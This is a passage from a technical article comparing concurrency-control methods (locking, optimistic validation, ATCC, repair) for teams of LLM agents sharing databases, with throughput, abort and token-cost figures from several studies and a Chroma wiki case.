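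Zhou and colleagues compared ATCC with Wound-Wait (a locking method) and Silo (an optimistic method) at three levels of contention. They ran short ordinary transactions alongside the simulated agents.

| Contention | Share of reads | Where queries go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | spread evenly | ATCC about 3% slower than optimistic control |
| Medium | 90% | half go to a tenth of the rows | short transactions keep aborting optimistic agents; locking slows the short transactions |
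| High | 50% | three quarters go to a tenth of the rows | optimistic agents almost never finish; ATCC completes 2.2 times as many agent transactions as locking |

Optimistic concurrency control can keep agents from completing any work when they share data with ordinary software. A program that finishes in a millisecond can commit thousands of times while an agent is working, and any of those commits may invalidate the agent's work. Total throughput can still look healthy because it includes the program's commits.

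These simulated agents paused for only 1 to 20 milliseconds between queries, and Zhou and colleagues estimated token use with a formula. The flight-booking test used a real model, which they call ChatGPT-4.0. In that test, ATCC completed about 2.5 agent transactions per second, twice as many as locking and two and a half times as many as optimistic control. Estimated token use per transaction was about 33,000 under optimistic control and 13,000 under ATCC. With locking, total throughput, including the short transactions, was about a tenth of ATCC's. These results are good evidence for adapting the concurrency control method to the phase of a task, at least in a database that can buffer writes. ATCC wouldn't help on a live cluster, where writes can't be buffered.

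### Losing less work

In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes a different compromise at Chroma, a database company. This is a vendor's account of its own product, a memory system in which many agents write a shared wiki. An early version merged the agents' edits with Git, and Escriva says it "threw away more finished work than anything else we tried". In the eight calls that Escriva examined, the agent gave up three times after repeated conflicts and four times because the page had changed since the agent read it. In the eighth, the agent correctly found that its edit was no longer needed. Eight calls are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show a loss that token counts don't measure, since an agent uses fewer tokens when it abandons its edit.

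Chroma's replacement takes an exclusive lock on a page when an agent first reads it. If an older job needs that page, the newer job loses its locks and restarts, but its writes remain, so the agent can see what it finished and continue from there. An earlier version with shared read locks interrupted agents more often, which is consistent with the deadlocks Lyu and colleagues saw when agents tried to turn shared locks into exclusive ones.

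Escriva does not compare speed or token use, and the method works only if half-finished tasks are acceptable. A wiki with three of five planned edits is still useful. But in the refund shop, an agent that loses its lock after paying 70 and before updating the balance leaves the balance at 100 instead of 30.

A designer can also avoid rerunning the model. In Zheng and colleagues' PostgreSQL tests, serializable transactions had to retry in every controlled trial where another program changed the row. Ordinary code repeated the check and the write with the agent's existing proposal, and the median time was 0.68 milliseconds. A condition check took 0.19 milliseconds and a version check 0.10. These checks take almost no time compared with a minute of reasoning, so the main saving comes from rejecting fewer proposals. Suppose 20 percent of proposals meet a changed row, and three quarters of those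 changes are harmless. On Khan's line, rejecting every proposal that meets a changed row adds about 22 percent to the token bill, while rejecting only those that meet a harmful change adds 5.5 percent.

When the model does have to redo its reasoning, it may not have to start from the beginning. Yang and colleagues suggest rolling back its *KV cache*, the stored computation for the text it has already processed, so that it can resume from just before the stale read. They propose this as a research direction and don't measure the saving.

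### Choosing by contention

When few commits fail, validation is the best default. Agents don't have to wait, and the method doesn't depend on their judgement. At an abort rate of 5 percent, it adds about 5 percent to the token bill. When aborts are this rare, the main reason to choose another method is that an agent needs to take an action the system can't hold back until commit.

Repair seems to use fewer tokens than optimistic control once conflicts are common enough. In Lyu and colleagues' trials, each abort added roughly 87 percent of the tokens used by a serial run. If that held at lower contention, optimistic control would match CoAgent's 15 percent overhead at about 0.17 aborts per trial, or one abort in every six trials. The true crossover is probably lower, because CoAgent's overhead would also shrink with fewer conflicts to repair. Repair suits conflicts that affect a small part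 of a long task, provided the team can accept that an agent will sometimes wrongly dismiss a notification. If the team can't accept that and the data allow rollback, late locks on the busiest items are a better choice.

When nearly every task conflicts with every other and each conflict affects most of the work, agents should take turns. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with pairs of agents, locking gained only 4 percent over serial execution, a small gain for the work of handling deadlocks and undoing writes. Locks are more useful in a larger team where only some agents compete, because the others can keep working, but a test with two agents can't show that benefit.

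These boundaries are rough because nobody has compared locking, validation and repair on the strongest current models. Lyu and colleagues used DeepSeek v4 flash, and Khan's cost figures come mainly from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but didn't compare methods of conflict control. Faster models would shorten both locks and retries, while longer tasks would make each abort waste more work. Nobody has published abort rates from deployed teams either, but a company can estimate its own by logging which commits a version check would reject before enforcing it.
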